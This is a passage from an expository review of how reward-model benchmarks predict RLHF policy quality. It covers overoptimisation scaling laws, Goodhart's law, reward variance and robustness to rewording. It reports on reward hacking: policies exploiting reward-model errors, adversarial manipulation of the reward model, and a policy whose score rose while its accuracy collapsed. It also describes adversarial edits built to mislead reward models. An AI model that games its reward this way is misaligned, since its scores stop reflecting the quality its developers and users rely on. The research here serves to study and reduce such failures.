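If b is 0.1 and e is 1 point, the correlation is 0.89 when the reward models differ widely (s = 20), 0.45 when they are all fairly similar (s = 5), and 0.20 when s = 2. In all three cases, a one-point higher benchmark score predicts the same improvement in the policy. A study that includes a few very bad reward models will therefore report a high correlation even if the benchmark helps little in choosing between two good ones. Developers usually face that choice, since they can reject a reward model trained on flipped labels without a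 benchmark.

The benefit of a better score also levels off, so the narrower range is not the whole explanation here. Between the worst reward model and the best of the poor ones, the benchmark score rose by 35.9 points and the policy's result rose by 18.4, about half a point for each benchmark point. At that rate, the nine sound and matched reward models should have produced policies almost 10 points apart, but the actual spread was 1.2 points.

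Even that spread may be mostly due to chance. Two of the nine reward models have the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, so presumably only their random seeds differ, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. Two of the Llama-based reward models also share all their listed settings, and their policies differ by 1.3 points. If training a reward model again with the same settings can change its policy's score by about a point, a benchmark could have ranked these nine policies correctly only by luck.

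Malik and colleagues took their PPO settings from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which compares the two training methods. They report that this earlier study also found that reward models with different scores on accuracy benchmarks performed similarly well in PPO. Together with the near tie between PPO and DPO, this suggests that once the reward models were good enough, something other than their accuracy limited these policies. Possible causes include the starting policy, the training prompts and the limits of the nine tests, but the experiments do not separate them.

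### Reward models from another lineage

The three reward models that scored highest on RewardBench 2 were also the best at choosing answers in best-of-16, but they were the worst training signals for PPO among the sound reward models. These three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the others started from Tulu models. The published results allow a fairly clean test of the effect of the starting model, because several reward models were trained for one epoch at the same learning rate.

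| Starting model of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (two runs) | Tulu | 60.0 and 59.1 | 59.5 and 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (two runs) | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 and 71.9 | 54.5 and 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 58.5 |

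With the Tulu data, switching to the Llama starting model raised the benchmark score by about 10 points but lowered the policy's result by 3 to 4. With both datasets, the same switch raised the benchmark score by 4 to 5 points and lowered the policy's result by 5 to 6. This loss almost cancels the benefit of training, since the policy scored 54.1 before training.

Mismatched training prompts had a smaller effect. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference data, and a reward model trained only on the Skywork data had no training on prompts of that kind. It scored higher on the benchmark than the reward models trained only on Tulu data, but its policy finished 1 to 2 points below theirs.

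Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with the Llama-based reward models at a weaker KL penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05), and the gap remained. They did not establish its cause. Both starting models were built on Llama 3.1 8B Base. The team also left out reward models that use a different tokenizer from the policy, because these are complicated to use in PPO. So the experiment doesn't show what happens when the reward model comes from an entirely different family.

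Other studies suggest that a mismatch does not always do so much harm. In the POLAR experiments by Dou and colleagues, described earlier, the same Skywork reward model improved policies from three different families by 1.8 to 2.8 points each, though it cannot have shared a lineage with all of them. Those gains were modest, however, and the study did not include a matched version of the reward model, which might have done better.

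Malik and colleagues conclude that developers using PPO should follow the recipe of the leaderboard's top reward model to train a new one from their own policy's lineage, rather than download the top model itself. For best-of-n, where the same reward models did very well, they consider the leaderboard a reasonable guide.

### Human votes on nine trained policies

The tests in these PPO runs were automatic. Frick and colleagues instead asked whether reward model scores predict what people think of the resulting policies. They chose nine popular reward models that scored high on RewardBench and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

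The team trained with DPO. They collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena users and the rest from tests of knowledge and mathematics, and drew 16 answers to each from the starting policy. All nine reward models scored the same answers. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and the answer at a randomly drawn position in that model's ranking became the rejected answer. For a given prompt, that position was the same for all nine, so the nine datasets differed only in how the reward models scored the answers.

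Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models over six days in September 2024. The table lists the resulting ratings next to each reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes.

| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on PPE votes | Arena rating of the policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
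| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
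| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The choice of reward model clearly mattered. The best policy rated 38 points higher than the untrained model, which implies an expected win rate of about 55% against it. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is almost nine times as large, had a rating of 1228, so the best policy closed about three quarters of the gap. Four of the nine policies were reliably better than the untrained model. Another four rated 2 to 6 points below it, which is well within the margin of error, so voters showed no detectable preference between these policies and the untrained model.

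Reward model size did not reliably predict policy quality. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy, and the smaller of the two InternLM2 reward models did much better than the larger. Shared lineage between the reward model and the policy didn't help much either. The Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B had no measurable effect on a policy from the same family, while InternLM2-7B came third. But DPO uses the reward model only once, to label pairs before training starts, so the lineage effect in PPO may not apply to DPO.

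Frick and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.77 between PPE's measures and the Arena ratings. For the simplest measure, overall accuracy on human votes, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.71. Both values are uncertain. With only nine policies, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared dozens of combinations of measure and category on the same nine policies, and the best of so many will tend to look better than it is.

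Much of the correlation depends on the two Athene reward models, which came first and second on both accuracy and rating. Without them, the correlation between overall accuracy and rating falls to about 0.28. OffsetBias, for example, predicted votes slightly less well than a rule that always picks the longer answer, yet its policy came fourth. Several of the people who built the Athene models also helped create PPE, but voters didn't know which policy was which, so this overlap doesn't make the votes less valid.

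Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena ratings. This is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it seems, because the team had picked all nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores. The scores therefore covered only a narrow range, where small differences mean little. Still, the result suggests that by late 2024 developers could no longer use RewardBench to choose among the leading models.

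The experiment also covers only one starting policy. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model, because it keeps generating new answers and so gives the policy more opportunity to overoptimise.

### Which measurements predict better

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on individual pairs of answers was the best predictor of its policy's rating, while how well it ranked 20 whole language models had almost no predictive value. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came closest to the voters' ranking of the 20 models (a rank correlation of 0.95), but it had the lowest accuracy on single votes, and its policy was no better than the untrained one. A plausible reason is that a policy in training needs feedback on which of its own answers is better, and a reward model can fail to provide this even when it correctly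 ranks one language model above another overall.

A reward model's scores in its weakest areas may also be more informative than its average score. When the team rescaled the scores for each category of prompt and gave priority to the lowest ones, the correlation with the Arena ratings rose, peaking at 0.80 for accuracy. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. But the improvement is small for an experiment with nine policies and needs confirmation on others.

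How well a benchmark predicts policy performance also depends on which answers it compares. Wen and colleagues built test sets from answers of known quality and checked which sets best predicted the results of best-of-n and PPO. For best-of-n, the most useful pairs had a middling chosen answer and a poor rejected one. For PPO, they had a very good chosen answer and a middling rejected one. PPO changes the policy more, so later in training most answers are good by the starting policy's standards, and the reward model has to distinguish good answers from very good ones, which a benchmark with obviously bad rejected answers doesn't test.

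Building the test from the policy's own answers brought no consistent benefit. When the test answers came from Llama 3 8B, the model the team later optimised, the rank correlation rose slightly for PPO (from 0.61 with RewardBench's original answers to 0.65) but fell for best-of-n (from 0.75 to 0.64).

Adding more answers per prompt had a modest but steadier effect. Using five answers instead of two raised the rank correlation between accuracy and policy results from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of answers, fewer prompts with more answers each generally worked better than more prompts with two answers each. This advantage shrinks after accounting for labelling effort, because ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two. In a simulation with a fixed number of noisy comparisons, extra answers still helped up to a point for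 best-of-n but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

Accuracy on the kind of task a developer cares about was the best guide to results on that task with best-of-n, but not with PPO. With best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with maths results, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompts. With PPO, the correlation was only 0.15, lower than for any other category, including safety (0.31). Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another when a single policy trains on all of them. The link between accuracy and PPO results also kept weakening as the team reworded more of the test prompts, even when the meaning stayed the same.

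Two studies from 2026 propose new measures. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ordering as equally harmful, although some do no damage in training and some may even help. Its "harm-aware" versions of accuracy account for the likely damage. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, they usually tracked policy performance after RLHF more closely than ordinary accuracy did, but the link was still weak in some cases.

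*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow the preferences of individual users, and reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. It criticises earlier validations for relying on question-answering tests or general verdicts from automated judges. A benchmark should best predict results on tasks that resemble its own questions, so this finding is most relevant to developers who want a personalised policy.

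### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasoning, so researchers can also check whether a model reached the right verdict for a good reason. In principle, a model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason will eventually reward the wrong thing. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user upset about a failed presentation. One reply is sympathetic and happens to contain a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. A benchmark would count a reward model as correct if it preferred the sympathetic reply because of its bullet points, but a policy trained on that model's verdicts may learn to write more bullet points.

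Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores differed by less than one percentage point on each of three preference datasets: HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 (as pairs) and PPE's human votes. They then used each model to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

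To look for the cause, the team had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for every correct label and then check whether the reward model's reasoning contained the decisive point. They combined the two requirements into a fidelity score:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons)

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B had an accuracy of 74.7%, but it gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, so its fidelity was 30.6%. Qwen3-14B had nearly the same accuracy, 74.1%, but a higher fidelity of 44.5%.

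They also trained new generative reward models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in two ways. One method rewarded the model for every correct verdict. The other, called R-Align, rewarded a correct verdict only if another language model also approved the model's reasons. The table lists each reward model's accuracy and fidelity on HelpSteer3, and the average score over eight tests of the policy trained with it. The policy averaged 53.9 before training.

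| Reward model | Accuracy | Fidelity | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

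Training on verdicts alone made the 14B reward model more accurate but worsened its reasons, and the policy trained with it barely improved. Training on reasons as well raised the policy's average score by about 2 points at both model sizes. The entire gain came from tests of conversation and general instructions. With the best reward model, the policy's scores on mathematics, science, programming and precise instruction following all fell slightly below their starting levels.

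Across these six reward models and RRM-32B, the correlation with the policy average was between 0.22 and 0.38 for accuracy, depending on the dataset, and between 0.92 and 0.96 for fidelity. Much of this gap is due to RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Accuracy was thus a reasonable guide among the six closely related reward models, but not for RRM-32B, which came from elsewhere and scored as high on accuracy as Qwen3-14B. Checking the reasons would have revealed the problem with RRM-32B before anyone trained a policy with it.

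The evidence still comes from one policy, seven reward models and a measure that the team designed. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other models matched them, and it has the highest fidelity on two of the three datasets when used as a reward model. Lai and colleagues checked its judgements against those of human annotators, but they acknowledge that a preference can have several valid reasons, so a strict comparison with one explanation may penalise a sound alternative. The measure also can't be applied to ordinary reward models, because they don't explain their preferences.

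## Why can a more accurate reward model produce a worse policy?

Pairwise accuracy measures only how well a reward model ranks the answers in a fixed test set. A model that does well on this test can still train a policy badly. Its scores may become unreliable as the policy's answers change, which leads the policy to overoptimise, or they may be too close together on the answers the policy actually writes, so the policy barely learns.

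### How true quality rises and then falls

Tracking true quality throughout training takes far more human judgements than most teams can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT study as the gold reward, in place of human judgements. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each one, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.

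With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the results:

best-of-n: gain in gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and b reflects how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The second curve is probably inaccurate very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

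The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). With the invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of d² = 4.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, 16 samples give 90% of the largest possible gain, and the decline after the peak is so slow that the gain would return to zero only at about 24 million samples. If b were half as large, the gain would peak at about 24 million samples, which a developer using best-of-n would never reach in practice.

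Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results with up to 1,000 samples. When they tested it with up to 60,000, it also fit the results they had not used to choose it.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is where log d = a/b − 1. The same invented coefficients would put it at a KL divergence of about 400, although real coefficients differ between the two methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the trained reward model's own score, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

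### What a better reward model changes

Larger reward models led to higher peaks with both methods. For reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted the results for reward models of every size, and only the coefficient *b* fell as the models grew. Most of the benefit of a larger reward model therefore came from slower overoptimisation rather than faster improvement at the start.

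More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Four times as much data raised the gold reward substantially, whereas repeating the same data four times made no difference.

A larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. The gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

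In general, then, better reward models lead to less overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to best-of-n, whatever their size and amount of training data. But this is only a tendency, and a and b can vary separately. Suppose one reward model has a = 1 and b = 0.25, as above, and another has a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. The first gives better answers up to about 15 samples. Beyond that the second is better, and at 147 samples it leads by 1.2 to 1.0. A test set of ordinary answers mostly measures what determines a, so it could rank the first reward model higher even though the second produces the better policy.

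### Why the gold reward falls

Overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their results using four versions of the law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

The mildest version, regressional Goodhart, involves only the random errors covered in the previous section. True quality then rises by less than the score, but it keeps rising if the errors are normally distributed, so this version cannot explain a fall in true quality.

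Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that held in the training data no longer holds outside it. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, and at some point the extra length stops helping. A benchmark with answers of ordinary length would not reveal the problem.

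In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an uninformative answer doesn't make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

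The curves also leave out errors in the labels, because they measure only the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. When people approve wrong answers, as the evaluators described earlier did, the labels differ from what people really want, and that gap adds to the problem.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and related methods, measuring quality by win rates as judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in win rates is better established than the exact formula. Adding a length correction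 to the training objective did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length cannot have been the only weakness.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the largest gain that a given amount of data can support:

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

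Here s is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the argument assumes that they give no information about any others. A policy can then do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those compared. If quality is normally distributed, the expected best of N answers is at most s · √(2 log N) above the average. Assuming that comparisons give no information about other answers is a severe simplification, since developers train reward models precisely to judge new answers.

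To test the rule, the team had a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels and measured the peak gold reward with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which was better. Curves in √M (80.3%) and M (57.1%) fitted much worse. For the two larger reward models, √(log M) was more clearly the best fit.

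Data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. On the √(log M) curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons yields a gain about 11% smaller than going from 3,000 to 30,000, despite adding ten times as many comparisons. According to the theory, the KL divergence a developer allows should also grow with log M, so it should rise by only about 2.3 nats when the data increases tenfold.

Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, going from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They also didn't train any policies. They approximated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to the high-scoring answers in a fixed pool, but a policy in training can produce answers that were unlikely to be in the pool.

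### A rising score and falling accuracy

In an extreme case, Sahoo and Shenk (2026, *Better Call Reward*) trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions. Its reward rose steadily during training, from about −0.5 to +1.7, while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

The reward was a hand-written formula, not a learned reward model. It counted citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and ignored whether the answer was correct. The result therefore shows what optimising a bad score can do, but not how often a reward model trained on human preferences would fail this way.

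Most of the fall came from missing answers, which counted as wrong. The prompt required a final line with "yes" or "no", and the share of responses that included one fell from 90.0% before training to 10.9% afterwards. The formula rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, but generation stopped at 256 tokens, which is less than 308 words. The policy learned to fill the available space, and the final line was probably cut off in many cases. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet distinguish this from a learned tendency to avoid answering. Running the trained policy with a higher token limit would help separate the two explanations.

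It is unclear whether legal reasoning also got worse. The trained policy was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 test questions it answered, compared with 55.6% before training. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it answered only five and got one right.

With a learned reward model, too, a policy's score can rise while its results collapse, as happened with RRM-32B in the experiment by Lai and colleagues. A crude formula can still improve win rates, as it did for Singhal and colleagues, but theirs set a target length and was used with a KL penalty.

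### The same ranking with different gaps

A policy can also do badly because its reward model gives answers scores that are too close together. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average score, and accuracy doesn't measure the size of that difference.

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt with equal probability, and two reward models both rank them correctly.

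| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the best answer | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Score of the middle answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score of the worst answer | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.17 | 0.00007 |
| Probability of the best answer after one training step | 39.0% | 33.4% |

The last row is for a very simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, trained with a learning rate of 1. Reward variance is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because only answers the policy is likely to write contribute much.

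Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes training slow. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least a constant divided by the cube root of the average reward variance across the training prompts. This holds for both the score used in training and the gold reward. In the example, reward model A's variance is 2,500 times as large as B's, so the minimum time is about 14 times as long with B. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, while real training estimates gradients from samples.

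They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model gives one very good answer a high score and all others scores near zero, mostly in the wrong order. The policy quickly learns to give the good answer, and the order of the rest hardly matters. This result covers only simplified policies like the one in the example. It also doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because at almost any level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others.

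Multiplying all of B's scores by 50 would solve the problem in the example. Real training is harder to fix this way, because estimates of a very small gradient may be mostly noise, which rescaling amplifies too. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, rescaling did not change the overall pattern. A reward model may also give clearly different scores to most answers but nearly equal scores to the ones that a particular policy writes.

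With a KL penalty, small reward gaps limit how strongly the policy favors the best answer, even if training continues indefinitely. Under the formula behind DPO, the optimal policy multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, reward model B's gap of 0.02 between the best and worst answers makes the best one only about 1.5 times as likely as the worst. The policy would give the best answer about 40% of the time. With reward model A, it would give the best answer almost every time.

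### Testing the effect of reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy and ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs written by the policy and pairs from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gold reward's scores without changing their order. They rescaled all the reward models to make them comparable.

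| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

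The team trained the policy three times with each reward, using RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less computing power than PPO. The policy improved much more slowly with the compressed gold reward than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward did. The learned reward models' advantage fades with longer training, because the gold reward levels off sooner when the policy is trained on them and may fall through overoptimisation.

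After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 across the six reward models. It correlated negatively with accuracy, at −0.28 for accuracy measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy measured on the dataset's. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

The negative correlations depend partly on the compressed gold reward, which no developer would build. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers have a correlation of 0.999, so comparing these models cannot show which of the two matters. The evidence for a separate effect of variance comes from the two versions of the gold reward.

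The five trained models show how a benchmark can mislead. The one with the highest accuracy on the dataset's answers (76.2%) had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers and the lowest reward variance. Razin and colleagues report that reward models of this kind were poor at training policies and tended to cause overoptimisation.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

A prompt may have two excellent answers, with one reward model giving a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model. It will learn slowly from the other, which gives nearly everything it writes the same low score. A policy that sometimes writes the second answer but almost never the first will learn faster from the second reward model. Razin and colleagues use this example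 to prove that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

They then trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward differed between policies. High variance alone was not enough. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised the reward it assigned the most, but it was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise as much. Differences in variance might also help explain why reward models from another lineage did badly in the PPO runs described earlier.

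Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem of small gaps because it uses only the order of the scores. In the example, it would always select the same answer with reward model A as with B. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n with any policy and any number of samples. But real reward models make mistakes, so best-of-n can still overoptimise when a large sample includes answers that the reward model overrates.

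### What the remedies achieve and cost

Most developers rely on a KL penalty to limit overoptimisation. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, it raised the trained reward model's score but left the gold reward unchanged, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. In the length experiments by Singhal and colleagues, however, removing the penalty lowered win rates. A drawback of the penalty is that it discourages every change to the policy, including good ones.

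*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a penalty that targets suspicious answers instead. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short internal summary. The model is trained to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest, which should remove irrelevant features such as length. The team found that answers exploiting the reward model had summaries far from those of the starting policy's answers, a pattern they tested with four language models and 15 datasets. Their method penalises this distance, so the policy can change its wording freely as long as the summary stays in the normal range.

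The same distance can also serve as a warning sign during training. Miao and colleagues suggest flagging an answer if fewer than 1% of the starting policy's answers would be as far out, and tracking whether the share of flagged answers rises. They report that their reward model consistently gives higher win rates than a standard one, and that the new penalty improves results further. GPT-4 judged the answers, so the win rates may share the biases of automated judges discussed earlier. The method also requires training a special reward model, and it could flag an answer that is unusual because it is better than what the starting policy would have written.

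Another remedy is to combine several reward models in an ensemble, so that a policy gains little by exploiting a mistake that only one model makes. Miao and colleagues cite two studies in which this reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues, who wrote one of them, say in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Averaging cannot remove errors that the models share. Suppose half of the variance of each model's error is shared and half is independent. Averaging five models reduces the independent half to a fifth of its size, so the total variance falls only from 1 to 0.6, and no number of models could bring it below 0.5. Five models also take five times as much compute to train and run. Averaging their weights into one model, as Ramé and colleagues proposed, avoids the extra compute for running them.

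The most direct response to a changing policy is to collect new comparisons of its current answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the gold reward increases by

b · d · log k

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 10, the gain would rise from 4.2 with one reward model to 7.7 with four. This is a best case because it assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. Using more reward models would not reduce the losses from random noise.

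Experiments support the general idea. Bai and colleagues, as described earlier, got a better policy when they included comparisons of newer replies. When Razin and colleagues trained reward models using the policy's own answers for 75% of prompts instead of none, accuracy on such answers rose from 58.7% to 65.6% and the reward variance nearly doubled, but accuracy on other answers fell by 3 points. Going from 75% to 100% raised accuracy on the policy's answers by only 0.4 points and lowered it on the others by another 10. The gold reward supplied these labels for free, but a developer who relies on human labels has to pay for new ones each time the policy changes.

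## How far do the gains carry to other prompts, languages, users and tasks?

A reward model learns from particular prompts, answers and labellers, but developers then use it with others. Under this mismatch, called distribution shift, the reward model may rank answers less accurately, and a policy trained with it may lose its advantage. Most studies measure only the reward model's accuracy.

### Unfamiliar prompts and wording

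LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested how unfamiliar prompts and answers affect a reward model's accuracy and calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it correctly ranks about 80% of the pairs on which it is 80% confident. Unfamiliar prompts lowered accuracy, and unfamiliar answers lowered it more. This is a problem for policy training, which steadily changes the answers even when the prompts stay the same.

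Reward models can also make mistakes when familiar material is reworded or reformatted. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the prompts and answers of RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes are trivial, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others paraphrase the text or add typos. The more adversarial ones are meant to mislead the reward model, for example by adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one.

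All ten leading reward models in the study lost accuracy, and on some of the 28 changes they did worse than chance. The most accurate of the seven that output an ordinary score lost its lead on 18 of the changes. One reason for the losses is that part of the original score on maths came from recognising the format of the answer. RewardBench always puts the result of a correct maths solution in a box and the result of an incorrect one under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from more than 95% to 73%.

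Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. The training data rate each answer, and the loss is

loss = (r(answer) − s)² + α · (r(answer) − r(paraphrase))²

Here s is the rating in the training data, and α is the weight on consistency, set to 10. The table compares this model with one trained on the same data without the second term.

| RewardBench section | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | Consistent, original text | Consistent, altered text |
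|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model scores higher on the original text of all four sections, so a developer choosing by RewardBench would pick it. The consistent model is more accurate on the altered text in every section except Safety, which the training data did not cover. The benefit also extends beyond paraphrases. On Chat Hard, paraphrasing hurts both models about equally, but the other changes lower the standard model's score by an average of 17.1 points and the consistent model's by 8.9.

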